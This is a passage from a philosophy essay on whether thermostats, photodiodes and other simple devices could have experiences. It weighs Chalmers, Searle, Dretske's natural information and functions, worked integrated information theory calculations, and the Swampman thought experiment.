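*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Searle's side with a much simpler device, a logic gate whose output is at 5 volts only when both its inputs are. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 5 volts means "false", the same gate computes "or", though nothing in it has changed. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) grants that such labels depend on an observer, but says that a state's role in the mechanism does not. This answer fits Chalmers's account, in which information states have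 no labels. The thermostat's heating state has a different effect from its other two states, whether we call it 0, 1 or "cold".

The remaining objection is that information explains nothing if it is found everywhere. Chalmers replies that everything has mass too, and nobody thinks the notion of mass is empty. We explain the sun's strong gravity by its particular mass, not by the mere fact that it has mass. A theory of consciousness would likewise refer to a system's particular organisation and information. This seems right, even for simple systems, since a pebble's small mass explains its weak gravity. Chalmers also says that the specific properties will occur in only a few systems. That may be true of the properties that matter for human consciousness, but many things have three states. If three states are enough to give a thermostat simple experiences, a traffic light presumably has such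 experiences too.

It is also odd for experience to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions the philosopher Tim Maudlin's question of whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change what the system experiences. Suppose someone tapes over a thermostat's cooling contact one January night. The device runs as before, but it now has two possible states along the pathway to the machinery instead of three. It is hard to believe that the tape changes what it is like to be the thermostat at midnight. Bishop (2002) developed a related challenge in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, arguing only that any open system goes through the sequence of states that a machine goes through on one run. Pointing to what the machine would have done at other temperatures doesn't refute this weaker claim. Bishop's argument threatens the link between information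 and experience more than it threatens Chalmers's claim that information is objective, because whether there is tape on the contact doesn't depend on any observer.

### Tree rings

In a seasonal climate, a tree usually adds one ring a year, so the number of rings depends on its age. This case fits Fred Dretske's 1981 notion of natural information. Roughly, a signal carries the information that something is so if, under the conditions that actually hold, the signal makes it certain and it would not have been certain otherwise. If the tree has grown exactly one ring a year, eighty rings carry the information that it is eighty years old, and they carried it before anyone cut the tree down. Unlike Shannon's information, this kind has content that can be stated in a sentence. Chalmers refers to Dretske only to say that Chalmers's own notion of information has at best an indirect connection with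 semantic information of this kind.

Searle could accept the correlation but refuse to call it information until someone reads it. To that extent the disagreement is about a word. But the rings differ from his standard examples of derived meaning because nobody assigned what they indicate, so a forester has to find it out. A manufacturer can decide whether a mark on a dial reads 20 or 68, but a forester who decides that each ring stands for ten years will get the tree's age wrong.

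Natural information also differs from belief in two ways. It runs in both directions, as correlation does, so the tree's age carries information about its rings too. And it can't be false. A closed heating contact guarantees that the strip is below 20°C, but it guarantees the same about the room only if the strip and the room are sure to agree. A lamp or an anticipator can make them differ, and then the contact carries no information about the room in Dretske's sense, rather than false information. Dretske later used functions to explain how a state could be mistaken, but Searle thinks functions depend on observers too.

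Information can be independent of observers even if people have to decide what counts as "the conditions that actually hold". Trees sometimes miss a ring in a very dry year, for example, and somebody has to decide whether to count such years among the relevant conditions. In the same way, people choose where to measure a river's width, but the width at that place doesn't depend on them.

The rock on the shelf also carries natural information, since it expands as the room warms. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) allows that a rock may carry physical information in this weak sense, but denies that it computes anything unless it has, among other things, a physically organised way for its states to be read out. In a thermostat, the contact and the wires provide this readout. This difference between the two objects exists whether or not anyone notices it.

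### Who picks out the thermostat?

Chalmers distinguishes thermostats from rocks by saying that we pick out thermostats, but not rocks, as information-processing systems. In his view, this gives a thermostat a "canonical" information space, and the experiences associated with that space count as the thermostat's own. This seems to require someone to pick the thermostat out, even though Chalmers insists that information is objective.

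If people decide what information a thermostat carries, Searle's remark about thermostats applies. Suppose a thermostat is lost in a remote forest. Its contacts still open and close as the temperature changes, but they no longer control anything. Chalmers need not say that it has lost all its experiences, because its metal strip still affects its surroundings. He can say that all the experiences exist anyway and that people decide only which ones to call the thermostat's, much as they decide where a mountain ends. In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" he suggests something similar for minds, ascribing mental properties to a physical system paired with one of the computations it implements.

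This keeps observers out of the basic laws, but then there is no single answer to what it is like to be a thermostat. A furnace and a needle already give the strip two information spaces, and the surrounding air and the screws that hold it add more. If the unrestricted principle is true, each of these spaces has its own experiences. In that case, without people to prefer the pathway to the furnace, the thermostat is like the rock, an object that contains systems with experiences.

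Chalmers could instead look for a feature of the device itself that makes its pathway special, perhaps that the contact turns a gradual change into a sudden one. But natural objects do this too. Ice can slowly push a boulder towards the edge of a cliff until the boulder falls. If sudden changes are what matter, some boulders have canonical information spaces, regardless of what we pick out as an information processor.

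Chalmers considers counting only "natural" causal relations, but this would require the kind of distinction he declines to rely on in his paper on rocks. Some philosophers had objected that Putnam's groups of states were unnatural. Chalmers answered that no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states seemed able to support this objection, and that the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. The distinction would need to be objective for the same reason if it were used to decide whether a thermostat has experiences.

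Unlike a person, a thermostat can't identify itself by thinking and talking about its own states. Its canonical information space therefore has to come either from us or from a law that nobody has yet stated.

If everyone died one January and a furnace kept running in an empty house, the contact would still close at 19°C, the thermostat's three states would still have different effects, and a closed contact would still guarantee that the strip was below 20°C. So the thermostat would still carry information in Chalmers's sense and in Dretske's, despite Searle's argument. But the 20 on the dial would no longer stand for anything to anyone, and the room couldn't be too cold for anyone. Searle is right that this sort of information depends on minds. Nobody would be left, either, to say which of the strip's many effects belong to the thermostat as such. If experience accompanies all physical information,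 the house may contain a great deal of experience, but Chalmers has given no reason to call three of those experiences the thermostat's own.

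## Integrated information theory on photodiodes and thermostats

Integrated information theory includes a rule for deciding which information is a system's own. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004 and has revised it several times since. Like Chalmers, he speaks of differences that make a difference, but he counts only those that a system makes to itself. When a thermostat's contact closes, it makes a difference to the furnace, and Chalmers counts that difference. Tononi would count it only if the furnace were part of the same system and could affect the contact in return. Chalmers was looking for this sort of restriction, though it still allows some very simple things to have experiences.

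### Setting, recording and cutting

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start with five properties that they think every conceivable experience must have: it exists for whoever has it, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite borders, and it has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each property, and propose that something is conscious if and only if it has all of them. They present this step as an inference to a good explanation, not a proof.

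The calculation begins with a table of probabilities. To build the table for a system with a few parts, each either on or off, an experimenter sets the parts to every possible combination in turn and records how likely each combination is to come next. The theory uses nothing else about the system, so it doesn't matter what the parts are made of or what anyone uses them for. It treats things outside the system only as background.

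From the table, one can calculate how much the system's present state raises the probability of a particular next state, compared with the average over all starting states, and how much a particular earlier state raised the probability of the present one. The theory calls this information from the system's own standpoint, meaning that only causes and effects inside the system count. The phrase doesn't assume that the system has a point of view. Shannon's information, as Koch (2014) puts it in *The Biology of Consciousness*, concerns how an observer can decode a channel's inputs from its outputs. The theory's measure also counts all starting states equally, however rarely they occur, so unlike Shannon's H, it doesn't depend on how much of the year a thermostat spends heating.

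To find out how much of the information depends on the system being a whole, one cuts it into parts by replacing the signals between them with random noise. Let s be the present state and s′ the next state that s picks out most strongly. Then the integrated information on the effect side is

$$\varphi_e = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p_{\text{cut}}(s' \mid s)}.$$

The fraction shows how far the cut lowers the probability of s′, and the factor in front reduces the score of a system whose next state is uncertain. A similar calculation for the previous state gives φ_c, and φ is the smaller of the two. The unit is the ibit, a bit weighted by a probability. A system can usually be cut in many ways, and its φ is the value for the cut that does the least damage in proportion to the number of connections it could affect. If some cut does no damage, φ is zero and the parts don't form a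 single system.

When candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ has an experience. This rule is meant to settle a system's borders without anyone having to pick the system out, which Chalmers's account of the thermostat could not do. A separate number, Φ, measures how much experience the system has. It is the sum of what all the different groups of the system's parts contribute.

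Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, add a further requirement. They consider a part that always stays as it is. An experimenter can set it to on, then to off, and so discover the rule. But if nobody interferes, a part that is on has only one possible next state, and they argue that something with no alternatives can't make a difference to itself. They therefore measure two things, which on the effect side are

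$$\text{specification} = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p(s')}, \qquad \text{differentiation} = -\log_2 p(s' \mid s),$$

where p(s′) is the average over all starting states. Specification is zero if the system is completely random, and differentiation is zero if it is completely predictable. The new φ is the smallest of φ_c, φ_e and these two quantities, measured both forwards and backwards:

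$$\varphi = \min\{\varphi_c,\ \varphi_e,\ \text{specification},\ \text{differentiation}\}.$$

*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) already uses the revised measure and points out that a predictable system can have zero differentiation even if it is highly sensitive to cuts.

The revision fits awkwardly with the rest of the calculation, which still measures specification by comparing the present state with states that might occur only if an experimenter produced them. If those states count there, it isn't obvious why they don't also count as alternatives for a predictable system.

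### What happened to the photodiode

The theory's standard example of a simple device is a photodiode, a small light sensor. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) imagined a person and a photodiode in front of a screen that turns on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps when there is light. Both can distinguish light from dark, but Tononi wrote that the photodiode "presumably" doesn't consciously see anything. He thought the key difference was how much information each generates.

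In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) assign the photodiode one bit of information because it distinguishes two alternatives. A person who sees light rules out not only a dark screen but also a blue screen, a checkerboard and any frame of any film. Balduzzi and Tononi also use the example of a camera with a million photodiodes to show that information isn't enough for experience. The camera has an enormous number of possible states, but each photodiode works independently of the others, so the camera is a million separate devices rather than one system.

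If people and photodiodes differ only in how much information they integrate, a photodiode should have a little experience. Tononi accepted this in 2008, when he wrote that a photodiode with two states "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". Searle later quoted the passage in The New York Review of Books.

By 2014, whether a photodiode counted as conscious under the theory depended on its wiring. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, describe a photodiode with two parts, a detector and a predictor. The detector has two inputs from the light and one from the predictor, and turns on if at least two of the three are active. The predictor then copies the detector's state, so it serves as a memory, and its signal makes the detector more sensitive to the next light. Each part affects the other, and the device has a Φ of 1 and is,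 in their words, "minimally conscious". They also describe a second photodiode that has no experience, in which the detector passes its signal to an output and receives nothing back.

Oizumi and colleagues describe the first photodiode's experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". It would not be an experience of light, because the photodiode's detector and predictor constrain only each other. A thermistor, which responds to temperature, would have exactly the same experience if its parts were connected in the same way. They add that the quality of the experience would stay the same when the photodiode changed state. Chalmers's thermostat, by contrast, would have a different experience in each of its three states.

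Whether the photodiode is conscious also depends on the lighting. If both light inputs are active, the detector turns on regardless of the predictor. If neither is active, the predictor can't turn the detector on by itself. The return path makes a difference only when exactly one light input is active, as in the case Oizumi and colleagues analyse. Since the light counts as fixed background, the photodiode would have no experience in bright light or in the dark. By the 2025 formula, it has none in dim light either, because it is deterministic and so has no differentiation.

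### A sensor and a relay

A simpler example with two parts shows where these results come from. Suppose a sensor turns on when the room is cold, and a relay, an electrically operated switch, copies the sensor's state a moment later. The relay has no effect on the sensor. The room is cold and both parts are on.

The sensor will be on next because the room is cold, whatever the relay does. The relay will be on next because the sensor is on now. The present state therefore leads to "both on" with a probability of 1. Averaged over the four possible starting states, that probability is only ½, because half the time the sensor starts off and the relay copies it. So the present state provides log₂ 2, or 1 ibit, of information about the next one. But now cut the path from the relay back to the sensor. There is no such path, so the probability is still 1, and

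$$\varphi_e = 1 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1} = 0.$$

If the relay also sends a signal back to the sensor, and the room is at an in-between temperature where that signal determines whether the sensor is on, each part copies the other. The probability of "both on" is again 1, but the average over the starting states is ¼, which gives 2 ibits of information. If noise replaces the relay's signal to the sensor, the sensor comes on only half the time, and the loss is log₂ 2, or 1 ibit. If noise replaces the signals in both directions, the probability falls to ¼ and the loss is 2 ibits. The two losses are equal in proportion to the connections affected. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties in favour of the larger loss, so φ is 2 ibits, and working backwards gives the same figure.

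Real parts sometimes fail. If each part copies the other correctly only 90% of the time, the probability of "both on" is 0.81, and the 2023 formula gives about 1.37 ibits. The revised formula gives −log₂ 0.81, or about 0.30 ibits, because differentiation is now the smallest quantity.

A single part that acts on itself can't be cut, so it needs separate treatment, which has changed between versions of the theory. The default 2014 settings in PyPhi, the software for these calculations, give such a part no Φ. The 2023 version counts it as an indivisible whole, called a monad, and one of its example networks breaks up into a pair of parts and four monads. Mayner and colleagues keep monads, but find that φ is highest, at 0.427 ibits, when the part stays in its present state 74.4% of the time. The table compares the two formulas.

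| System | φ in 2023 (ibits) | φ in 2025 (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and relay, no return path | 0 | 0 |
| Two-part loop, fully reliable | 2 | 0 |
| Two-part loop, each part 90% reliable | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| Monad, fully reliable | 1 | 0 |
| Monad, 90% reliable | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Monad, 74.4% reliable | 0.43 | 0.43 |

### The thermostat on the wall

An ordinary thermostat has feedback, but most of it runs through the room. The strip closes the contact, the furnace heats the air, and the air warms the strip. If we count only the box on the wall as the system, the room is background. The box is then like the sensor and relay with no return path, so its φ is zero.

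If we include the furnace and the room, the path becomes a closed loop. For a ring of six parts, each of which copies the one before it fairly reliably, Albantakis and colleagues calculate a φ of 1.74 ibits and a small Φ of 7.65. By the same reasoning, a heated house might have an experience that belonged to the strip, the furnace and the room together, and not to the thermostat. It would have this experience only while the furnace could affect the room's temperature. A heatwave would break the loop, because the room would stay warm whether or not the furnace ran.

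It is doubtful whether a room full of air could count as one part of such a loop. A large part must have a higher φ than any system that could be made from its smaller parts, and in principle one should check every scale from atoms upwards. If some cluster of atoms in the strip had a higher φ than the loop, the cluster would have the experience and the loop would have none. Nobody can do this calculation for a house. Albantakis and colleagues say that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems with a few parts.

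Some thermostats also have a return path inside the box. When the circuit closes, the anticipator warms the strip slightly, which tends to open the circuit again. At most temperatures this makes no difference, because the room's temperature already determines whether the strip bends far enough. Near the switching point, the extra warmth can determine whether the circuit opens, and the strip and the circuit then form a two-part loop. The strip reverses the circuit's state rather than copying it, but the calculation is the same.

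The magnet beside the contact makes the contact act on itself. Between 19°C and 20°C, a closed contact stays closed and an open one stays open, so the contact behaves like a monad. If it is perfectly reliable, its φ is 1 ibit by the 2023 formula and zero by the 2025 one. On the revised measure, a worn contact that sometimes slips could therefore have a higher φ than a new one. Mayner and colleagues would not expect any real contact to be perfectly predictable. They argue that fluctuations in the surroundings, and differences among the small-scale states that make up one large-scale state, leave some uncertainty about what a large part will do next. So a thermostat could have a very small φ between 19°C and 20°C, and none at other temperatures.

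A thermostat's Φ has little to do with how well it works. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that each open a gate after counting eight coins. All three behave identically and go through equivalent sequences of states, but one has a Φ of 21.01, another has a Φ of 3.64, and the third breaks up into three smaller systems. Two thermostats that keep a house equally warm could also differ in Φ.

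Like Chalmers's account, the theory also implies that taping over an idle contact could change an experience, which seemed hard to believe when his account implied it. Albantakis and colleagues compare a five-part network in which one part happens to be off with the same network when that part is stuck off. Every part is in the same state in both cases, but the stuck part drops out of the system and Φ falls sharply, to 3.35. They accept this consequence and predict that silent neurons in a brain contribute to experience if they are able to fire, but not if someone has disabled them.

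### Searle against Koch and Tononi

In January 2013, Searle reviewed a book in which Koch defended integrated information theory. He made his usual objection that information depends on an observer and so can't explain consciousness, which exists without one. Koch and Tononi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that their theory also starts from the premise that consciousness exists whether or not anyone observes it. They agreed that Shannon's information depends on observers, but said that integrated information is a new notion that measures the differences that make a difference to the system itself. They also denied that the theory implies everything is conscious. Under the theory, they said, only the systems with the most integrated information are conscious, so individual Americans are conscious but the United States is not.

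Searle replied by quoting Tononi's statement that a photodiode has 1 bit of consciousness. Searle thought this refuted any theory that implied it. He said the information in a photodiode exists only for someone who knows what the device does, and that "the photodiode by itself knows nothing". He thought the same was true of Koch's other examples, such as smartphones and protons. On panpsychism, he only quoted Koch's book, which calls integrated information theory "an elaborate version of panpsychism".

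Searle is right that a photodiode knows nothing, but integrated information theory doesn't require it to know anything. In the loop of sensor and relay, the probability of "both on" would fall from 1 to ¼ if noise replaced the signals, even if nobody knew what the circuit was for. However, someone has to divide the circuit into parts and states to do the calculation, so the result might still depend on an observer. According to the theory, the right division is the one with the highest φ. Which division that is doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, though nobody can work it out for a real device.

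Searle's last objection is better. Even if Koch and Tononi could define integrated information without mentioning observers, he would still want to know why a system that had it should feel anything. Albantakis and colleagues reply, in effect, that an experience and a system's structure of causes and effects are one thing, described from inside and from outside, so there is no further step from the structure to the feeling. But Searle wanted a reason to believe this claim. They argue that it accounts for the five properties they started with and for how space feels, and that measures inspired by the theory have helped to tell conscious people from unconscious ones. This evidence gives some support to a link between such structures and experience in human brains, but it would fit equally well if the two were correlated there without being identical.

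Searle could have been friendlier to integrated information theory than he was. He believed that brains produce consciousness through their causal powers, that something made of other materials might have the same powers, and that running a program is not enough. Tononi and his colleagues agree, and they also propose what those powers are. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a computer could in principle do everything a person does and experience nothing, or nothing like what people experience, because of how it is physically organised. A follower of Searle could therefore use the theory to complete his, but would have to accept that a loop of two unreliable switches has a trace of the same power. Searle's reaction to the photodiode suggests that he would have rejected this.

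### Grids, and two meanings of "information"

Critics have also complained that the theory attributes experience to the wrong things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large but very simple array of logic gates, which did nothing intelligent, could have more integrated information than a human brain. In the 2023 version, six parts connected in a ring have a Φ of 7.65, whereas six parts connected as a lattice, with different connections for each part, have a Φ of 11,452. Someone who doubts that a ring of six switches feels anything is unlikely to change their mind because the switches are connected differently.

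Tononi accepted that a grid could be conscious. Albantakis and colleagues point out that much of the cortex, especially towards the back of the brain, is arranged like a lattice, and that the structure of such grids matches the way space feels extended. They add that having many connections is not enough for consciousness. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, which they attribute to its division into small modules that work almost independently.

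This is a reasonable defence of using the theory for brains. A strange result about grids is weak evidence against the theory, since nobody has reliable intuitions about what grids feel. For the same reason, its defenders can't cite the grid as a success. Recent tests on human brains don't settle whether the theory is right about simple devices, because they rely on other ways of judging whether a person is conscious, and researchers have no such check for a photodiode.

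Björn Merker and colleagues, and the neuroscientist Romain Brette, have objected that the theory confuses two senses of information. An experience is informative in that it is this particular experience and not another, whereas a circuit's state is informative in that it changes the probabilities of other states. It isn't clear that the first requires the second. A creature that could feel only warmth would apparently still have a feeling with a definite character, although there would be no other feelings for it to rule out. Tononi's defenders can reply that they infer the physical property as the best explanation of the felt one, and don't claim that "informative" means the same thing in both cases. The theory's 2025 revision makes this inference harder to defend, because it requires that the system not fully determine its own next state, and nothing in the feeling of warmth suggests that.

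The philosopher Philip Goff makes a related objection in *The Integrated Information Theory*, a review of a later book by Koch. He thinks information of this kind may capture the structure of an experience but not its qualities, such as the feel of cold ice. A colour-blind scientist could learn everything about how the brain states behind colour vision constrain one another and still not know what it is like to see red. Koch compares asking why integrated information should feel like anything to asking why the laws of quantum mechanics hold, and is content to leave both questions unanswered. Goff replies that a theory may leave its starting points unexplained, but that consciousness is what this theory is supposed to explain.

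Goff also points out that the five properties might be necessary for experience without being sufficient. If so, we could still conclude from a φ of zero that the box on the wall feels nothing, but we couldn't conclude from a positive φ that the whole heating loop feels something.

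## Does being designed rule out experience?

In integrated information theory, a thermostat's φ depends only on the present causes and effects among its parts, so it is the same whether an engineer or an accident put the device together. Many people feel that the engineer matters. The engineer chose the strip, the contact and the switching temperatures but didn't put in any feelings, and it seems that the device can contain only what its makers put in.

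That thought is too vague to assess, but Dretske developed a precise theory that implies something like it. He held that what an experience is like depends on what the senses have the function of detecting, and that the right kind of function comes from evolution, not from anyone's plans.

### Gauges and senses

McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, describes Dretske's strategy as starting with a property, representation, that plainly physical things can have and that shares some features of thought and experience, then working up from there to minds. In Dretske's sense, a thing represents a temperature if and only if it has the function of indicating that temperature. Indication itself can't be wrong, any more than tree rings can, but a thing can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so, as a faulty speedometer does when it reads 100 miles an hour in a parked car.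 Dretske can therefore say that a lamp below a thermostat causes a real mistake, because it prevents the strip from performing its function of indicating the room's temperature.

Dretske argues in *Experience as Representation* that experiences are representations. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat experiences something pink, although nothing in the room, and probably nothing in the person's brain, is pink and rat-shaped. Dretske compares this with a radar screen that shows an aircraft coming from the east when there is no aircraft. He thinks that what it is like to hallucinate the rat consists entirely in the properties that the experience represents something as having. This would explain why nobody finds the pinkness by looking inside the person's head, just as someone who can't read Chinese can examine every mark in a Chinese book and still not know the story. So Dretske would agree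 with Chalmers that taking a thermostat apart and finding no feeling inside doesn't show that it has no experiences.

Gauges get their functions from people. Dretske calls this kind of representation conventional, and it is close to Searle's derived intentionality. Dretske calls representation in the brain natural, because nobody assigned brain events their meaning. As Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske's 1995 book gives natural functions two sources. It ties experience to the functions that the senses inherit through evolution, and thought to the functions that learning adds. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult who looks from the same angle, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. Dretske compares learning to putting numbers on a blank speedometer dial, which lets a driver use a pointer that already moved with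 the car's speed.

A thermostat's strip gets its function of indicating temperature from its manufacturer. That function is therefore conventional, so Dretske's theory implies that the thermostat has no experience.

On Dretske's account, evolution alone wouldn't be enough for experience either, because an inherited representation is an experience only if learning can put it to use in thought. Skokowski's example is an early stage of vision that picks out points where brightness changes sharply. People inherit this ability, but they can't learn to recognise the signals themselves, and there is nothing it is like to have them. Natural selection also gave the human brain a thermostat, which sets off sweating and shivering, but any of its signals that can't reach thought would fail the same test. A simple thermostat that had evolved would therefore still have no experience by Dretske's standard,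 because it can't learn.

### The cold and the electrician

Dretske's account of causes shows why he cared where a function came from. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with the thermostat in his own house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the device turns on the heater and not the washing machine. That happens because somebody wired the thermostat to the heater, which Dretske calls the structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, describes structuring causes in general as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect.

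Engineers connected the strip to the furnace partly because it indicates temperature. They would not have done so if it had bent with humidity instead. But what the strip indicates mattered only because engineers knew how it bends and wanted warm houses. Suppose, by contrast, that a rat gets food whenever a tone sounds, and learns to run to its dish when it hears the tone. Some state of its brain came to control the running because that state indicated the tone. On Dretske's theory, the state thereby acquired the function of indicating the tone, without anyone intending it. Natural selection does something similar for the senses over many generations.

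In both the thermostat and the rat, what a state indicates helps explain why the parts are connected as they are, but only the thermostat's explanation involves somebody's purposes. This difference is clear, but some cases fall in between. Breeders improved the bloodhound's nose by mating the dogs that tracked best. Their purposes are part of the structuring cause, yet nobody doubts that a bloodhound smells things. Dretske could reply that breeders only refined a sense that evolution had already supplied. That seems right about dogs, but it makes experience depend on how much of a mixed history was natural, and it is hard to see why it should.

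Ludwig objects that Dretske's functions can't explain why a state controls movement, because the state acquires its function only by coming to control movement. The explanation is what the state used to indicate. Ludwig was writing about beliefs, but if experiences are also states with functions of this kind, what the rat feels now would seem to make no difference to what it does now. Dretske could say that he meant functions to help explain how an animal's parts came to be connected, not what triggers its movements. But someone who snatches a hand from a hot stove supposes that the pain triggered the movement. Searle makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's theory, arguing that it leaves consciousness unable to explain anything people do.

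### Swampman

The best-known test of historical theories is a story the philosopher Donald Davidson tells in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, seems to recognise his friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles there.

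Davidson still thought he and Swampman would differ. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. When he makes the sound "house", it means nothing, because he never learned it in a setting that could give it a meaning. Davidson didn't see how his replica could have any thoughts.

But Davidson says in a footnote that an object created by accident or artifice could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire the right causal history. He was writing about thought and meaning, and those passages don't settle whether Swampman would feel a burn. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan quotes Davidson's story beside a similar one she had published in 1984, in which molecules come together by cosmic accident to form someone's double. She denied that the double would have beliefs or hopes, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history, but she allowed that it might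 be conscious in exactly the way the original was. So a philosopher can hold a historical theory of belief without holding one of experience.

Dretske thought that an experience is a representation, and that a state can represent something only if evolution or learning has given it the right function. He accepted that biologically identical organisms with different histories could therefore have very different experiences. Swampman is the extreme case, because he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so his states have no functions and he has no experiences. On Dretske's view, he would feel nothing if he touched a flame, even though he would scream, run for water and describe the pain in detail.

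Dretske acknowledged that many philosophers accept such results for beliefs but insist that a liquid must look the same to two identical people, whatever they believe about it. To weaken that conviction, he imagined a chance duplicate of his old Toyota and argued that its fuel gauge couldn't be broken, whatever the pointer did, because it had never had a function it could fail to perform. He also argued that people can't notice that they are having an experience of red unless they have the concept of red. It is widely accepted that concepts depend partly on things outside the head, so he thought people had no good reason to treat experience differently.

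The car example shows how functions depend on history, but it doesn't help with experience, because nobody thinks there is anything it is like to be a fuel gauge. The argument about concepts shows at most that two identical people with different experiences wouldn't notice the difference, which is no reason to think their experiences do differ. Dretske says that someone can be aware of red without having the concept of red, so the two people's experiences could be the same even if their concepts were not.

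*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adapts Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* on Swampman's behalf, asking whether he doesn't laugh when tickled. Defenders of historical theories can answer that a good theory may overrule an intuition about a case that will never arise. This is reasonable if the theory explains ordinary cases better than its rivals. But Dretske allowed that somebody might find a plausible theory of representation that, unlike his own, doesn't conflict with the intuition. His reason for overruling it would then be much weaker.

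Another article, *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, argues that the thought experiment fails because Swampman comes into existence suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. That may affect whether he would take himself to be Davidson, but it matters less to whether he would have experiences, since the question then is whether he would see anything at all from where he stood.

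Ludwig describes a simpler case. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by citing his reasons. The point seems even stronger for experience. A man with toothache who learned that he was five minutes old wouldn't conclude that his tooth had never hurt. Dretske's theory implies that he should. It also implies that if he was certain of the toothache, he could infer that he had ancestors without any biological evidence.

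Dretske could reply by appealing to his account of introspection. He says that when someone tries to attend to the taste of a wine, there is nothing to attend to except the wine. So the man may learn by introspection that his tooth hurts without learning that he is having an experience. This reply is consistent with the rest of Dretske's theory, but most people are far more certain that a toothache is an experience than they are of any theory about functions.

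### Building a thermostat and building a brain

Chalmers considered the complaint that one could build a thermostat oneself without putting any consciousness in. Chalmers answers it in a few sentences, which amount to this argument:

1. Someone could build a thermostat without adding consciousness as an ingredient.
2. In principle, someone could build a brain without adding consciousness as an ingredient.
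3. The brain would be conscious anyway.
4. So the fact that nobody put consciousness into a thing doesn't show that the thing lacks it.

We can't tell whether a device has experiences just from the fact that its designers didn't add them as an ingredient. A chemist can make both water and glass without adding wetness as an ingredient, but only the water is wet.

The argument depends on what counts as building a brain. Chalmers mentions reproduction and development, which he says produce consciousness without anyone having to add it. Dretske could accept that example, because a child's senses inherit functions that natural selection gave to its ancestors' senses. To include artefacts, the argument needs a brain that a laboratory assembles from raw materials. Dretske rejects the premise that such a brain would be conscious. When the technicians switched it on, it would be in Swampman's position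 or, at best, have the conventional functions they had given it.

Dretske did not think this put minds beyond human engineering. The title of his essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* states his own opinion, although he admitted that he couldn't specify the sense in which it was true. On his theory, the makers would have to provide a history as well as parts. For thought, a period of learning might be enough, so he was willing to credit a robot with thoughts once it had learned from its surroundings. Experience would take much longer. If machines copied themselves with small variations, and the ones with better sensors left more copies without anyone choosing them, their descendants' sensors could come to have natural functions. So design rules out experience in a new machine, but not necessarily in its remote descendants.

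Searle accepts the premise that Dretske rejects. In the exchange that followed his review, he agrees with Chalmers that we might in principle build a conscious machine out of nonbiological materials. If people can make an artificial heart that pumps blood, he sees no reason why they couldn't make an artificial brain that causes consciousness. In the review, he compares an artificial brain to a diesel engine that replaces a petrol one. The diesel engine can work differently, but it needs at least as much power to drive the car as fast. Likewise, an artificial brain would need at least the minimum powers by which real brains cause consciousness.

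Searle says there is no contradiction in the idea of a conscious thermostat. He thinks it is out of the question for anyone who takes biology seriously, because the thermostat on his wall doesn't have nearly enough structure. This objection is about the device's present structure, so it would apply equally to a thermostat that nobody had made. Searle also couldn't have adopted Dretske's objection, because he considers all functions observer-relative. If experience depended on functions, it would then depend on observers too.

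### Can distant history change a feeling?

Chalmers supports the premise about the built brain with a general principle about functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he says that two systems have the same sort of experience if they have the same organisation at a fine enough level of detail and are in corresponding states. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

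One of Chalmers's arguments starts by supposing that the principle is false. A silicon circuit that did exactly what part of someone's visual system does might then produce an experience of blue where the neurons produce red. Surgeons install the circuit in a woman's head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between the circuit and the neurons. As she looks at a red apple, they flip the switch back and forth. Her experience alternates between red and blue, but since her organisation stays the same, she says nothing and isn't even distracted. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone who was paying attention could miss such a change, and concludes that the experience would not have changed. Searle replies that Chalmers has shown only that her noticing behaviour would stay the same. They disagree about whether her conscious noticing must match that behaviour.

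Chalmers admits that even if the argument succeeds, it leaves a gap, because flipping the switch doesn't change anyone's past. The argument doesn't rule out that someone born in the southern hemisphere experiences green where a physical duplicate born in the north experiences red. He grants that this is coherent but sees little reason to believe it. A person's history can affect experience by changing the brain, but here the brains are the same, so the distant past would have a "nonlocal" effect on present experience, with nothing in the brain or nearby to carry it.

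Dretske need not accept this description. Davidson points out that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A sunlamp could produce exactly the same damage, but it would not be sunburn. The two burns differ only in their cause, and this difference requires no mysterious influence across time. If having an experience is like having sunburn in this respect, Chalmers's complaint about nonlocal effects does not apply.

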